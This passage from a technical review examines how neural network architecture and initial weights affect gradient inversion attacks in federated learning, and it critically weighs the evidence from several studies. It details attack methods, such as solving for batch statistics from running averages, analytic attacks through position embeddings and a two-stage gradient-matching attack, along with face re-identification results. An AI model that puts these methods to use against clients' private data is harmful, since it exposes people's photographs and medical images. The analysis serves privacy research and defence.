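A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every input value, so its gradients can reveal a single input exactly. For batches, the layer's width matters. SPEAR++ separated larger batches in wider layers, and CAFE's guarantee requires the width m to be larger than N.

A convolution applies one small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. If xₚ is the patch of pixels at position p and δₚ is the sensitivity there, the kernel's gradients for one image are

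∂L/∂w = Σₚ δₚxₚ

∂L/∂b = Σₚ δₚ

In a convolutional layer, the ratio of the weight gradient to the bias gradient is a blend of patches, so even a single photograph has the same mixing problem as a large batch. For example, a 3-by-3 kernel covers 1,024 overlapping patches in a 32-by-32 image. Most analytic attacks on image classifiers therefore start at a later fully connected layer and recover only internal representations.

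Pooling discards more detail. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the other values receive no derivative. Du and colleagues tested pooling and other small design choices by changing them one at a time in a simple convolutional network and attacking each version with gradient matching.

| Change | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 |
| No max pooling | 0.0000 |
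| No ReLU | 0.0011 |
| 4-by-4 kernels instead of 3-by-3 | 0.0012 |
| No dropout | 0.0043 |
| Padding of 2 pixels instead of 1 | 0.0071 |
| 2-by-2 kernels | 0.0299 |
| No biases | 0.0327 |
| Padding of 3 pixels | 0.0506 |
| 1-by-1 kernels | 0.1507 |

Du and colleagues count a reconstruction as failed above an LPIPS of 0.1, and only the 1-by-1 kernels exceeded that threshold. The original network already gave near-perfect reconstructions, so removing pooling or ReLU could improve them only slightly. They also say that removing dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, makes the attack substantially easier, but doing so changed the score by only 0.0001.

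They attribute these effects to how much information about the input each layer's output retains. That is plausible, but they didn't measure that information, and some changes have other consequences. For example, smaller kernels have fewer weights, so the attacker has fewer gradient entries to match.

### Activation functions and skip connections

The zeros ReLU produces make gradient matching harder, but SPEAR and the attacks on isolated examples depend on them to separate the examples in a batch.

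Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help gradient matching. If the layer computes f(I), the output with a skip connection is f(I) + I, and the derivative that reaches the input is

∂L/∂I = ∂L/∂O · (f′(I) + 1)

The extra 1 lets the signal bypass the layer. If f′ is 0.1 in each of five layers, a plain network multiplies the derivative by 0.00001, while a network with skip connections multiplies it by about 1.6.

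Du and colleagues cut individual skip connections in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Every cut made the reconstructions significantly worse, and cuts near the input did the most damage. Removing connections from DenseNets, which link each layer to all the earlier ones in its block, had a similar effect. The researchers conclude that skip connections put more information into the gradient. Their tests don't rule out the simpler explanation that weak derivatives make the search harder even when the gradient contains the information.

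Another experiment used GoogleNet, which contains blocks that apply kernels of several sizes side by side. Matching only the gradient of the first such block, which has 2.27% of the parameters, gave a better reconstruction (LPIPS 0.0879) than matching the full gradient (LPIPS 0.2047). The full gradient includes that block's gradient, so it can't contain less information. The extra entries must have made the objective harder to minimise. A failed attack on a full gradient is therefore weak evidence that the data is unrecoverable.

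To study how several features combine, Zhang and colleagues changed ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and attacked each version on CIFAR-10. One of the first changes was to the stem, the layers that turn pixels into the network's first features. The table shows selected steps in order, and each step includes all the changes above it.

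| Version | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.58 |
| Stem divides the image into separate 4-by-4 patches | 12.97 |
| 7-by-7 kernels | 13.40 |
| No activation or pooling in the stem | 15.43 |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 12.42 |
| One activation per block | 29.93 |
| One batch normalisation layer per block | 30.57 |
| Layer normalisation, and biases in all convolutions | 36.86 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 31.88 |

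Removing most activations had by far the largest effect, at 17.5 dB. In a separate test, the activation after the skip connection's addition mattered most. This fits Du and colleagues' results, because an activation there interrupts the direct path.

The other steps are harder to interpret because each effect may depend on the changes made before it. The switch to layer normalisation also added biases, which helped the attacker in Du and colleagues' test. Depth seems to matter less than these details. ResNet-101 scored 11.58 dB and Swin-S scored 37.85 dB, both close to the scores of their shallower relatives.

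### Batch normalisation and ResNet-18

Batch normalisation replaces a value z with

γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where γ and β are learned parameters. In inference mode, μ and σ are fixed, so the layer only multiplies and adds. In training mode, it computes them from the current batch, so changing one pixel can alter the normalised values of every image. Valadi and colleagues argue that this dependence makes the gradient harder to invert.

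They also found a way for a passive server to learn more from these layers. During training, each layer keeps a running average of its statistics, which some clients send back with their updates. With the usual momentum of 0.1, the update is

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch mean

Earlier attacks treated the new average as if it described the client's images, although 90% of it came from the server's own previous model. The server knows both averages, so it can solve for the batch mean. If the old average was 2.0 and the client returns 2.1, the batch mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0. The same calculation gives the variance, with a small correction for the number of values. The result is exact if the client took one training step and the server knows the momentum.

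The attack adds one term to Geiping and colleagues' objective, a penalty on images that don't match the recovered statistics. If the client doesn't share its averages, the attacker estimates the statistics from other images. The researchers gave the attacker the correct labels and switched off dropout.

Tests of the attack used batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images and two versions of ResNet-18. The original, post-activation version normalises after each convolution and applies a ReLU after adding the skip connection. The pre-activation version normalises and applies a ReLU before each convolution, which leaves the skip path clear. The table gives SSIM scores for clients in training mode.

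| Statistics used by the attacker | Pre-activation | Post-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact batch statistics | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Estimates from other images | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Running averages, as in earlier attacks | 0.030 | 0.013 |

Valadi and colleagues report recognisable content in the pre-activation reconstructions and none in the post-activation ones. The scores don't separate the two outcomes well. The best post-activation result, which they judged meaningless, has a higher SSIM than two of the three pre-activation results. Their conclusion therefore rests largely on looking at the images.

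This comparison also doesn't isolate normalisation, because the pre-activation version lacks the ReLU that Zhang and colleagues found most important. The comparison between modes isolates normalisation better. When the client computed its gradient in inference mode, the attack also succeeded on the post-activation network.

Valadi and colleagues suggest that normalisation that depends on the current input generally hinders inversion, while fixed normalisation enables it. Layer normalisation doesn't fit this pattern well. It uses the mean and variance of each example's own features, so it depends on the input in both training and evaluation modes. Yet Swin-T uses layer normalisation and is among the easiest networks to attack. The researchers describe their findings as patterns across models rather than causal claims, and note that the position of the normalisation also matters.

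Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the effect of layer normalisation to its learned scale and shift, which they say encourage overfitting. But batch normalisation has the same two parameters. Zhang and colleagues also don't report which mode batch normalisation was in during their gradient attacks, which makes their comparison of the two harder to interpret.

### Does the gradient point towards the image?

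To find out why attacks fail, Valadi and colleagues built a feasibility probe. It follows a straight path from random noise x₀ to the true image x*:

x(α) = (1 − α)x₀ + αx*

At points along the path, the probe measures how much a small step towards the true image improves the gradient match. It then tries ten random steps of the same length, using smooth patterns because pixel noise would rarely improve the match. If any of these steps improves the match more than the step towards the true image, following the gradient match won't necessarily lead a search to that image.

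The summary score ν is the proportion of comparisons in which a random step does better. A score near 0 means the objective favours the true image, and a score near 1 means it doesn't. The probe needs the true image, so it is a tool for auditors rather than attackers. It takes about a tenth as much computation as one attack.

The researchers used it on three object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a photograph. YOLOv8-nano and RetinaNet are convolutional, while DETR combines a convolutional network with a transformer. All tests used one image at a time, and the attacker knew the labels.

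| Detector | ν, training mode | ν, inference mode | Attack result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint structure in inference mode only |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | No recognisable content |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | No recognisable content |

DETR has the same score in both modes because its batch normalisation was frozen. RetinaNet also normally trains with frozen normalisation, and it resisted the attack in that setting too. RetinaNet's probe score in inference mode is lower than DETR's because the objective began to favour the true image in roughly the last third of the path.

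The researchers tested YOLOv8-nano with random weights, so the result is weak evidence about a trained detector. In inference mode, the gradient match changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the whole path. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic, the attack produced a uniform image, which could easily be mistaken for genuine resistance.

### Modern image classifiers

Vision transformers (ViTs) divide an image into patches and use attention layers to combine information across them. Valadi and colleagues tested one standard ViT and four related designs. Swin-T restricts attention to small windows, and its successor SwinV2-T applies normalisation after each attention or fully connected block instead of before it. MaxViT-T mixes attention with convolution, while ConvNeXt-T has no attention.

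For the first test, they adapted the networks to CIFAR-10 by reducing how much each stem shrinks the image. On ConvNeXt-T, for example, they replaced the 4-by-4 patches with overlapping 3-by-3 kernels, which raised the classifier's accuracy by about 13 percentage points. For the second, they attacked the original designs on 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs. Both tests used B = 1.

| Model | ν on CIFAR-10 | Attack on CIFAR-10, adapted stem | SSIM on ImageNet, original stem | Visible in the ImageNet result |
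|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.00 | Accurate from any start | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
| SwinV2-T | 0.05 | Accurate from any start | 0.338 | Traces of colour |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.01 | Only as good as the start | 0.343 | Traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.76 | Only as good as the start | 0.214 | Almost pure noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.09 | Only as good as the start | 0.017 | Almost pure noise |

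In one test, the researchers started the attack from the true image with a controlled amount of noise added. On MaxViT-T, the final LPIPS worsened from 0.014 to 0.131 as the starting image became noisier. Swin-T and SwinV2-T gave accurate reconstructions even from pure noise.

The attack worked on the version of SwinV2-T adapted for CIFAR-10 but failed on the original, which shows that results from an adapted network can be misleading. The stem, resolution and dataset all changed together, so the stem alone may not explain the difference.

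Swin-T was the only original design to reveal recognisable structure. Adding a second image to the batch reduced its SSIM from 0.387 (B = 1) to 0.108 (B = 2), and the reconstructions became almost entirely noise. However, this result comes from a single test.

Each setting used only one target, apart from the batches in the ResNet-18 test. The researchers chose the ImageNet photograph from five candidates because Swin-T leaked it most clearly, so another image might have been easier to recover from another network. The architectures also differ in many ways. The probe was uninformative on ImageNet, where ν was 0 for every model, including the resistant ones, because the random steps were too weak to compete at that resolution.

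The researchers interpret their failures as evidence that the gradients lack usable information. This is reasonable for MaxViT-T, where the objective often favours random directions. It is less certain for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, where the probe shows that the objective points towards the true image. Valadi and colleagues suggest that many different images match those gradients about equally well, but they didn't produce any such images.

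### Do transformers leak more than convolutional networks?

Two earlier studies concluded that transformers leak more. Zhang and colleagues compared several networks on CIFAR-10, using Geiping and colleagues' attack.

| Convolutional network | PSNR (dB) | Transformer | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.30 | MViTv2-T | 23.65 |
| RegNetX-4.0GF | 13.82 | DaViT-T | 25.92 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 14.70 | Swin-T | 36.24 |

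*GradViT* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) reached the same conclusion with 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photographs and B = 8. Its attack, also called GradViT, mainly matches the gradient for the first half of the search, then adds a learned image prior, which favours images that produce typical batch-normalisation statistics in a separate, publicly available ResNet-50. Another penalty discourages abrupt changes at the borders between patches, because the right patches in the wrong order may still match a ViT's gradient.

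| Attack | Target network | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradInversion | ResNet-50 | 12.93 | 0.484 |
| GradInversion | ViT-B/16 | 10.82 | 0.708 |
| GradViT | ResNet-50 | 11.64 | 0.454 |
| GradViT | ViT-B/16 | 15.52 | 0.295 |

Whether the ViT or the ResNet looks safer depends on the attack. The ViT looks safer under GradInversion but much more exposed under GradViT. Neither attack tests the two networks on entirely equal terms, because GradInversion had the private batch's normalisation statistics for the ResNet, which a ViT doesn't have, and GradViT's patch penalty is designed for transformers.

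GradViT's results on faces were more worrying. The researchers searched for each reconstructed face among 15,000 people and found the correct match for all four images in a batch of four and for six in a batch of eight. They tested each batch size once.

These findings and those of Valadi and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. All the studies that tested Swin-T on CIFAR-10 found it easy to attack. Zhang and colleagues failed to attack ResNet-50, much as Valadi and colleagues failed to attack the post-activation ResNet-18. The main disagreements concern ViT-B/16 at full resolution, and ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B on CIFAR-10.

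At full resolution, the image prior and the search explain much of the difference. Valadi and colleagues excluded learned priors because a server may not know what the client's data looks like. But GradViT's prior also worked on faces, which were outside the domain of the network that supplied it, so the server may not need to know the client's data in detail.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also measured how closely the gradients matched as they added each part of their attack.

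| Version of GradViT | Gradient mismatch | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the learned prior or patch penalty | 4.19 | 11.43 |
| With the learned prior | 3.13 | 11.29 |
| With the prior delayed to the second half | 3.05 | 13.40 |
| With the patch penalty | 2.33 | 15.52 |

The true images have a mismatch of zero, but the plain attack stopped at 4.19. If many wrong images had also matched the gradient, the attack should have found one with a mismatch close to zero. Adding the priors led to a closer match and better images. At least part of the difficulty with this ViT was therefore the search, which weakens the view that its gradients lack the necessary information. This test used a batch of eight, whereas Valadi and colleagues recovered almost nothing from the same architecture at B = 1.

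The stem is the likely explanation on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T kept the 4-by-4 patches that had made their ResNet easier to attack, while Valadi and colleagues replaced them. The parameter counts for Zhang and colleagues' ViT-B imply that it divided each 32-by-32 image into only four large patches, whereas a ViT-B/16 divides an ImageNet photograph into 196. Fewer patches should mean less mixing in the first layer. No one has tested this directly, and one result suggests the opposite, because Hatamizadeh and colleagues recovered images better from ViTs with smaller patches.

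Comparing scores across resolutions can also be misleading. The failed ResNet-50 reconstructions on CIFAR-10 had a mean LPIPS of 0.114, a better (lower) score than the 0.295 for GradViT's best ImageNet results, in which the objects are easy to recognise.

### Is attention responsible?

Zhang et al. and Hatamizadeh et al. attribute the risk in transformers to attention, but the evidence is weak. They attacked transformers using the gradients of one type of layer at a time. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

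| Gradients used | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-T, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16, ImageNet, B = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.70 | 36.24 | 15.52 |
| Stem | 67.43 | 34.38 | not tested |
| Attention | 39.61 | 17.72 | 13.56 |
| Fully connected blocks | 36.98 | 17.06 | 12.26 |
| Normalisation | 36.57 | 16.65 | not tested |

Attention layers leaked slightly more than the fully connected blocks in every comparison, but on CIFAR-10 the differences were no larger than the variation between images. The stem leaked far more than either. ConvNeXt-T has no attention, but Zhang and colleagues still recovered images from it at 31.88 dB.

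Zhang and colleagues argue that attention lets a network take in more of the image, which increases memorisation and therefore leakage. But memorisation is what a model retains after training, whereas gradient inversion uses the update from a single batch. They acknowledge that there is still no sound theoretical explanation.

The evidence that width increases the risk is somewhat stronger. GradViT's PSNR rose from 12.52 dB on the narrow ViT-T/16 to 13.66 dB on ViT-S/16 and 15.52 dB on ViT-B/16. A related family of transformers showed the same trend, with smaller differences.

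### Position embeddings and analytic attacks

Attention can also be open to an analytic attack. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *APRIL*, showed that for a single image

(∂L/∂z)zᵀ = Qᵀ(∂L/∂Q) + Kᵀ(∂L/∂K) + Vᵀ(∂L/∂V)

Here z is the attention layer's input, and Q, K and V are its three weight matrices. The server has every term on the right-hand side. If it also has ∂L/∂z, it can solve linear equations for z, provided that each patch's representation has enough dimensions for the number of patches.

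Many transformers reveal that derivative through their position embedding, the learned numbers that the network adds to each patch to mark its position. If the sum goes straight into the attention layer, the embedding's gradient equals ∂L/∂z. The attack can then recover a single image almost perfectly, no matter how complicated the rest of the network is.

A standard ViT normalises the sum before its first attention layer, which breaks this equality, so Lu and colleagues call the requirement a strong assumption. But *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports that APRIL's analytic attack worked on undefended ViTs with 1,000 ImageNet images. That is hard to reconcile with the original derivation, unless those ViTs connected the embedding directly to attention. The attack also has trouble with batches, because the equations then mix all the examples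 and give one meaningless image.

Position embeddings also matter for gradient matching. On a small transformer trained on handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues hid the position embedding's gradient, which made up only 6,528 of the model's roughly 7.1 million gradient entries. The attack then found meaningless images whose gradients closely matched the real gradient. Hiding a whole layer's gradient, with about 590,000 entries, didn't have this effect. So the attack's success can depend much more on which gradients the attacker sees than on how many.

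These cases show why a network that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. Gradient matching has to work through the whole network, so any activation or normalisation layer can disrupt it. An analytic attack uses the equations of one layer and depends little on the layers after it, which is how SPEAR succeeded on a network where gradient matching did poorly.

An architecture that blocks one attack can still be vulnerable to another. A standard ViT blocks APRIL's analytic attack, but GradViT recovered recognisable photographs from one at a batch size of 8. A pre-activation ResNet-18 begins with convolutions, so SPEAR can't recover its input images directly, but gradient matching can reveal some of their content. Neither design protects against a malicious server, which may insert a vulnerable layer into any architecture.

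The evidence for each feature is as follows.

| Design feature | Observed effect | Attack family | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected first layer | Allows exact recovery of inputs, including some batches | Analytic | Strong: proofs and several independent experiments |
| Wider fully connected layer | Allows recovery of larger batches | Analytic | Strong: theory and tests at several widths |
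| Wider transformer | Improves reconstructions | Gradient matching | Moderate: two model families in one study |
| Convolutions before the first fully connected layer | Limit exact recovery to internal representations | Analytic | Strong: follows from the algebra |
| Max pooling | Makes recovery slightly harder | Gradient matching | Weak: one small network that was already easy to attack |
| ReLU | Provides zeros that help to separate a batch | Analytic | Strong: several successful attacks rely on them |
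| Fewer activations | Make recovery much easier | Gradient matching | Moderate: large effect with a follow-up test, but one study |
| Greater depth | Makes little difference | Gradient matching | Weak: two pairs of networks |
| Skip connections | Make recovery easier | Gradient matching | Moderate: several networks in one study |
| Batch normalisation in training mode | Makes recovery harder than in inference mode | Gradient matching | Moderate: same networks in both modes, but few targets |
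| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | Makes recovery easier | Gradient matching | Weak: biases changed at the same time |
| Stem that divides the image into patches | Makes recovery easier on small images | Gradient matching | Weak to moderate: effects depend on other features |
| Attention | Reveals slightly more than fully connected blocks | Gradient matching | Weak: small differences, and networks without attention also leak |
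| Position embedding connected directly to attention | Allows near-exact recovery at B = 1 | Analytic | Strong, but standard ViTs lack this connection |

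## How do the initial weights and the stage of training change the risk?

A network's gradients depend on its weights as well as its architecture, and the weights change in every round of training. Baglin and colleagues note that early versions of gradient matching worked mainly on untrained networks. Later attacks also succeed on some trained networks, but the same network can leak much more at one stage of training than at another. The rule used to set the random initial weights can also make a large difference to how much an untrained network leaks.

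### Three things called initialisation

Papers on gradient inversion use "initialisation" for the model's random starting weights, for starting weights copied from a trained model, and for the image the attacker's search starts from. The attacker chooses this image after receiving the gradient, so it does not affect the client's model.

Random weights need a suitable scale. If they are too small, signals fade as they pass through a deep network, and if they are too large, signals blow up. Kaiming initialisation, named after the computer scientist Kaiming He, gives the weights of a neuron with n inputs a variance of 2/n. This keeps signals at roughly the same strength from one ReLU layer to the next. It has two versions:

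- Kaiming-normal draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2/n).
- Kaiming-uniform draws each weight from the range −√(6/n) to √(6/n), with every value equally likely.

For a neuron with 512 inputs, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.0625 in both the uniform and normal versions. About 8% of the normal weights are larger than 0.108 in absolute value, which is the maximum for the uniform weights.

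In a layer with no more neurons than inputs, orthogonal initialisation makes the neurons' lists of weights perpendicular to each other, so no two neurons respond to the same pattern.

### The attacker's first guess

*A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents the first systematic comparison of starting images. The attacks targeted single images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). The table gives the average number of search steps, with the success rate in brackets.

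| Starting image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 91.1 (87%) | 125 (100%) | 71.1 (86%) |
| Small random tile, repeated | 24.8 (98%) | 57.2 (99.5%) | 18.6 (99.7%) |
| Plain dark image | 34.0 (99%) | 57.5 (100%) | 34.0 (100%) |
| Another image from the training set | 23.2 (100%) | 35.3 (100%) | 13.3 (100%) |

A better starting image mostly made the attack faster. Wei and colleagues support this with a theorem in which the remaining error is proportional to the squared distance between the starting image and the solution, divided by the number of steps. But the theorem assumes a convex objective, and the attacker's objective for a deep network usually has many local minima.

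A good starting image didn't solve the mixing problem either. With a repeated tile as the starting image, the success rate on faces fell from 100% at a batch size of 1 to 76% at 8 and 13% at 16.

The starting image of the attacker's search matters more when the gradient does little to guide the search, as when Valadi and colleagues attacked ConvNeXt-T. Much of the apparent leakage then comes from the starting image, so a test that starts close to the private training image can exaggerate the risk.

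### Early evidence about random weights

The original gradient-matching attack, by Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), depended heavily on the model's weights. *SAPAG* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) tested it against a new attack on two untrained networks with sigmoid activations. The table gives PSNR in decibels for single CIFAR-100 images. On ResNet-18, the 2019 attack used a newer optimiser because it failed completely with its original one.

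| Network | Weights | 2019 attack | SAPAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Uniform | 43.91 | 55.91 |
| LeNet-5 | Normal | 3.75 | 32.43 |
| ResNet-18 | Uniform | 8.46 | 15.16 |
| ResNet-18 | Normal | 9.37 | 19.02 |

On LeNet-5, the 2019 attack recovered the data almost perfectly when the initial weights were uniformly distributed, but failed completely when they were normally distributed. Wang, Deng and colleagues observed that normal weights produced smaller gradients, with most entries close to zero and a few much larger ones. The squared Euclidean distance depends mostly on the large entries, so the small ones have little influence on the search.

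SAPAG replaces that distance with

Q · (1 − exp(−‖g′ − g‖² / σ²))

for each layer. Here g is the observed gradient, g′ is the guess's gradient, σ² is the variance of the observed gradient's entries, and Q gives more weight to layers near the input. The scale therefore adapts to the size of the gradient. The researchers argue that this stops a few large entries from dominating. As written, however, the exponential depends on the difference over the whole layer, so it rescales the influence of every entry in that layer equally. It can change the balance between layers, but not between large and small entries within one.

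The experiment also changed both the shape of the weight distribution and the size of the weights. The uniform weights ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.29. The normal weights followed the Xavier rule, which sets their variance from the numbers of inputs and outputs. In a LeNet-5 layer with 12 input and 12 output channels, that gives a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the uniform weights were about five times as large. The result may therefore reflect the size of the weights more than the shape of their distribution.

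The ResNet-18 results also suggest that normal weights are not always safer. SAPAG did better with normal weights on CIFAR-100 and faces, but worse on ImageNet. Even so, *Variance of the Gradient Also Matters* (2022), a follow-up by largely the same group, states generally that existing attacks succeed only with uniform weights and fail with other weights or during training.

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), which studies attacks through malicious updates, gives yet another ordering. It reports that Kaiming weights led to worse reconstructions than orthogonal weights or LeCun weights, whose variance is 1/n. Its proposed explanation is that weights that make training easier also make gradients harder to invert. The attack differs too much from SAPAG for a direct comparison, but the conflicting results suggest that the ranking of schemes depends on the attack and the network.

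### Gradient sparsity and reconstruction quality

*Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of weight initialisation so far, proposes that these differences are explained by gradient sparsity, the share of gradient entries that are zero. In a convolutional layer, each entry is the sum of the products of inputs and sensitivities over every position in the image. It is exactly zero if, at every position, the input or the sensitivity is zero, for example because a ReLU has switched off a whole channel.

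The researchers ran Geiping and colleagues' 2020 attack on a ResNet-18, using single images, 20 from CIFAR-10 and 20 from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs used at 224 by 224 pixels. "Transferred" weights come from a model trained on ImageNet.

| Starting weights | CIFAR-10 sparsity | CIFAR-10 PSNR (dB) | CelebA-HQ sparsity | CelebA-HQ PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming-uniform | 0.241 | 37.90 | 0.203 | 18.91 |
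| Orthogonal | 0.266 | 28.20 | 0.213 | 17.03 |
| Kaiming-normal | 0.284 | 22.65 | 0.240 | 13.32 |
| Transferred | not given | not given | 0.344 | 11.16 |

In both datasets, schemes with more zeros tended to give worse reconstructions. The Pearson correlation between sparsity and PSNR was −0.478 on CIFAR-10 and −0.677 on CelebA-HQ. A linear relationship with sparsity therefore accounts for about 23% of the variation in PSNR on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CelebA-HQ.

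For iDLG, which matches both the size and direction of the gradient, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was −0.555. Zhu, Yang and colleagues conclude that matching direction alone is less sensitive to sparsity. The reconstructions they show support this, but the difference between −0.478 and −0.555 is small for a sample of 20 images.

### Do the zeros cause the failures?

These correlations don't show that zeros make the attack fail, because changing the scheme changes many properties of the network at once, including which neurons fire, how strongly signals pass through it and how its neurons relate to one another. Any property that ranks the schemes in the same order would also correlate with PSNR. To isolate the effect of sparsity, researchers would have to change it while keeping everything else the same.

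Lost information also can't easily explain the size of the effect. On CIFAR-10, sparsity is only 4.3 percentage points higher with normal weights than with uniform weights, but PSNR is 15 dB lower. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so even with normal weights the gradient has roughly 8 million non-zero entries, far more than the 3,072 values in the image. Another figure in the paper gives the sparsity for orthogonal weights as 0.282. If that value is right, orthogonal and normal weights have almost the same sparsity, but their PSNR differs by 5.5 dB.

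The scale of the initial weights is another possible explanation. The two Kaiming formulas have the same variance, but PyTorch, the software the researchers used, creates layers by default with a Kaiming-uniform setting whose variance is a sixth as large. The researchers don't say which setting they used. Their main experiments also appear to use inference mode, in which an untrained network's batch normalisation still has its default mean of 0 and variance of 1. The normalisation layers then leave their inputs essentially unchanged, so any difference in scale carries through the whole network.

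The paper's defence tests provide some evidence about the effect of zeros, because they add them deliberately. Two of the three pruning methods left the example reconstruction at about 22 dB when they set 30% of the entries to zero, almost the same as with 10%. But pruning often removes entries that matter little, and this test used the researchers' new attack, so it doesn't establish what caused the older attack to fail.

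### Pretrained starting weights

Transferred weights had the lowest PSNR on CelebA-HQ, but they aren't necessarily safer. Zhu, Yang and colleagues also report the older attack's average PSNR over all four schemes. On CelebA-HQ, this average matches the four scores in the table. On CIFAR-10, it is 32.92 dB. If it covers the same experiments, transferred weights would have scored about 42.9 dB, more than any random scheme. The researchers also name transferred weights as a case in which attacks of this kind can recover facial features despite the low PSNR.

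The pretraining data can also matter. Badiya and colleagues varied it in their generator-based attack on single CIFAR-10 images, with and without the extra trainable parameters described earlier.

| Pretraining data | Generator attack (dB) | With extra parameters (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | 15.08 | 17.67 |
| ImageNet | 15.77 | 25.91 |

ImageNet pretraining improved the stronger attack by more than 8 dB but the basic one by less than 1 dB. Badiya and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters help more when the features are richer. Testing only the basic attack would have made the choice of pretraining data seem almost irrelevant.

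### A two-stage attack

Zhu, Yang and colleagues designed their attack to work with different initial weights. It is passive, uses one round and doesn't need the private batch's normalisation statistics.

The first stage searches for an image whose gradient points in the same direction as the observed gradient. It combines the usual cosine distance with a second one computed only over the entries where the observed gradient is non-zero, so the guessed image's gradient at the other entries doesn't affect the second distance.

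The second stage starts from that image and also matches the sizes of the entries. It adds up the absolute differences between the two gradients, dividing each by 1 + |gⱼ|, where gⱼ is the observed entry. An error of 1 therefore counts a tenth as much when the observed entry is 9 as when it is 0. Most entries of a typical gradient are far smaller than 1, so in practice the result is close to an ordinary sum of absolute differences.

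The table gives PSNR in decibels for ResNet-18 with Kaiming-normal weights and B = 1. LC25000 contains microscope images of lung and colon tissue.

| Dataset | Geiping and colleagues | Best older attack | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.65 | 25.50 | 47.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.13 | 25.86 | 45.67 |
| CelebA-HQ | 12.63 | 14.84 | 20.59 |
| ImageNet | 14.41 | 15.58 | 20.46 |
| LC25000 | 14.21 | 14.21 | 21.21 |

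On CIFAR-10, the gain over the best older attack is 22 dB, or a mean squared error roughly 170 times smaller. The abstract describes the gain as up to 200%, but a percentage change in a logarithmic score means little.

The two-stage attack has a smaller advantage on CIFAR-10 by other measures. Its LPIPS was 0.026, slightly worse than the 0.022 of AGIC, a 2022 attack that weights layers differently. The two-stage attack's mean SSIM was 0.894, which would be low if every image had a PSNR close to the mean of 47.7 dB. A few almost perfect reconstructions may have raised the mean PSNR, while others were much worse.

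The paper's ablation also raises doubts about sparsity as the explanation. On CelebA-HQ, adjusting the smoothness penalty raised PSNR from 13.33 to 14.82 dB. Adding special treatment of non-zero entries left it almost unchanged at 14.72 dB, and adding the second stage, which matches sizes, raised it to 20.59 dB. Most of the improvement therefore came from the second stage, not from the part designed to handle zeros. The first stage may still help by giving the second a good start, but the researchers don't report results for the second stage alone. The complete attack also had up to 60,000 search steps, compared with 30,000 for the older attacks.

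### Larger batches

The two-stage attack's advantage largely disappears at batch size B = 16. The table gives PSNR in decibels for CIFAR-10 at that size. HFGradInv is a 2024 attack that weights layers differently, and FedLeak is a 2025 attack that adjusts an image generator instead of individual pixels.

| Attack | Uniform | Orthogonal | Normal | Transferred | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 8.92 | 11.27 | 13.63 | 9.90 | 10.93 |
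| HFGradInv | 10.74 | 11.33 | 11.83 | 13.36 | 11.81 |
| FedLeak | 12.87 | 12.75 | 11.76 | 12.04 | 12.35 |

The two-stage attack has the lowest average PSNR, although its LPIPS and SSIM are slightly better than those of the other two attacks. At B = 32, its average PSNR falls to 10.44 dB. On faces at B = 16, it averages 13.21 dB and HFGradInv averages 13.36 dB.

The ranking of the weight schemes also changes. Normal weights were the hardest of the three random schemes for the older attack at B = 1, but the two-stage attack gets its best score with them at B = 16. All of these scores are so low that we can infer little about privacy from small differences between them.

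Zhu, Yang and colleagues also ran FedLeak in its original setup, with sigmoid activations and training mode. It did much better there than in their main experiments and outperformed the two-stage attack at B = 16. So the weight scheme is only one of several settings that can change which attack looks strongest.

### The same weight values in a different arrangement

The effect of random weights on leakage is clearer for the attack that recovers, checks and subtracts isolated examples. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi compared two initialisation schemes whose individual weights have the same distribution. In the independent scheme, each weight is drawn independently. In the mirrored scheme, every negative weight has a positive counterpart in the same neuron, so the neuron's weights sum to almost zero.

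Suppose the average image in a batch has four pixels, each with the value 0.5. A neuron with independent weights (−0.6, −0.2, −0.4, 0.3) gives −0.45 for this image, so it stays off for typical images and can isolate an unusual one. A neuron with mirrored weights (−0.6, 0.2, 0.6, −0.2) gives 0. Whether it fires depends only on how each image differs from the average, so it tends to fire for about half of the batch. If every neuron does this, the attack can't begin on a large batch.

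A histogram of all the weights would look the same under both schemes. The difference lies in the correlations between weights within a neuron.

In the main comparison, which applied the same 1% reduction to positive weights in both schemes, the recovery rates were as follows.

| Dataset and batch size | Independent | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|
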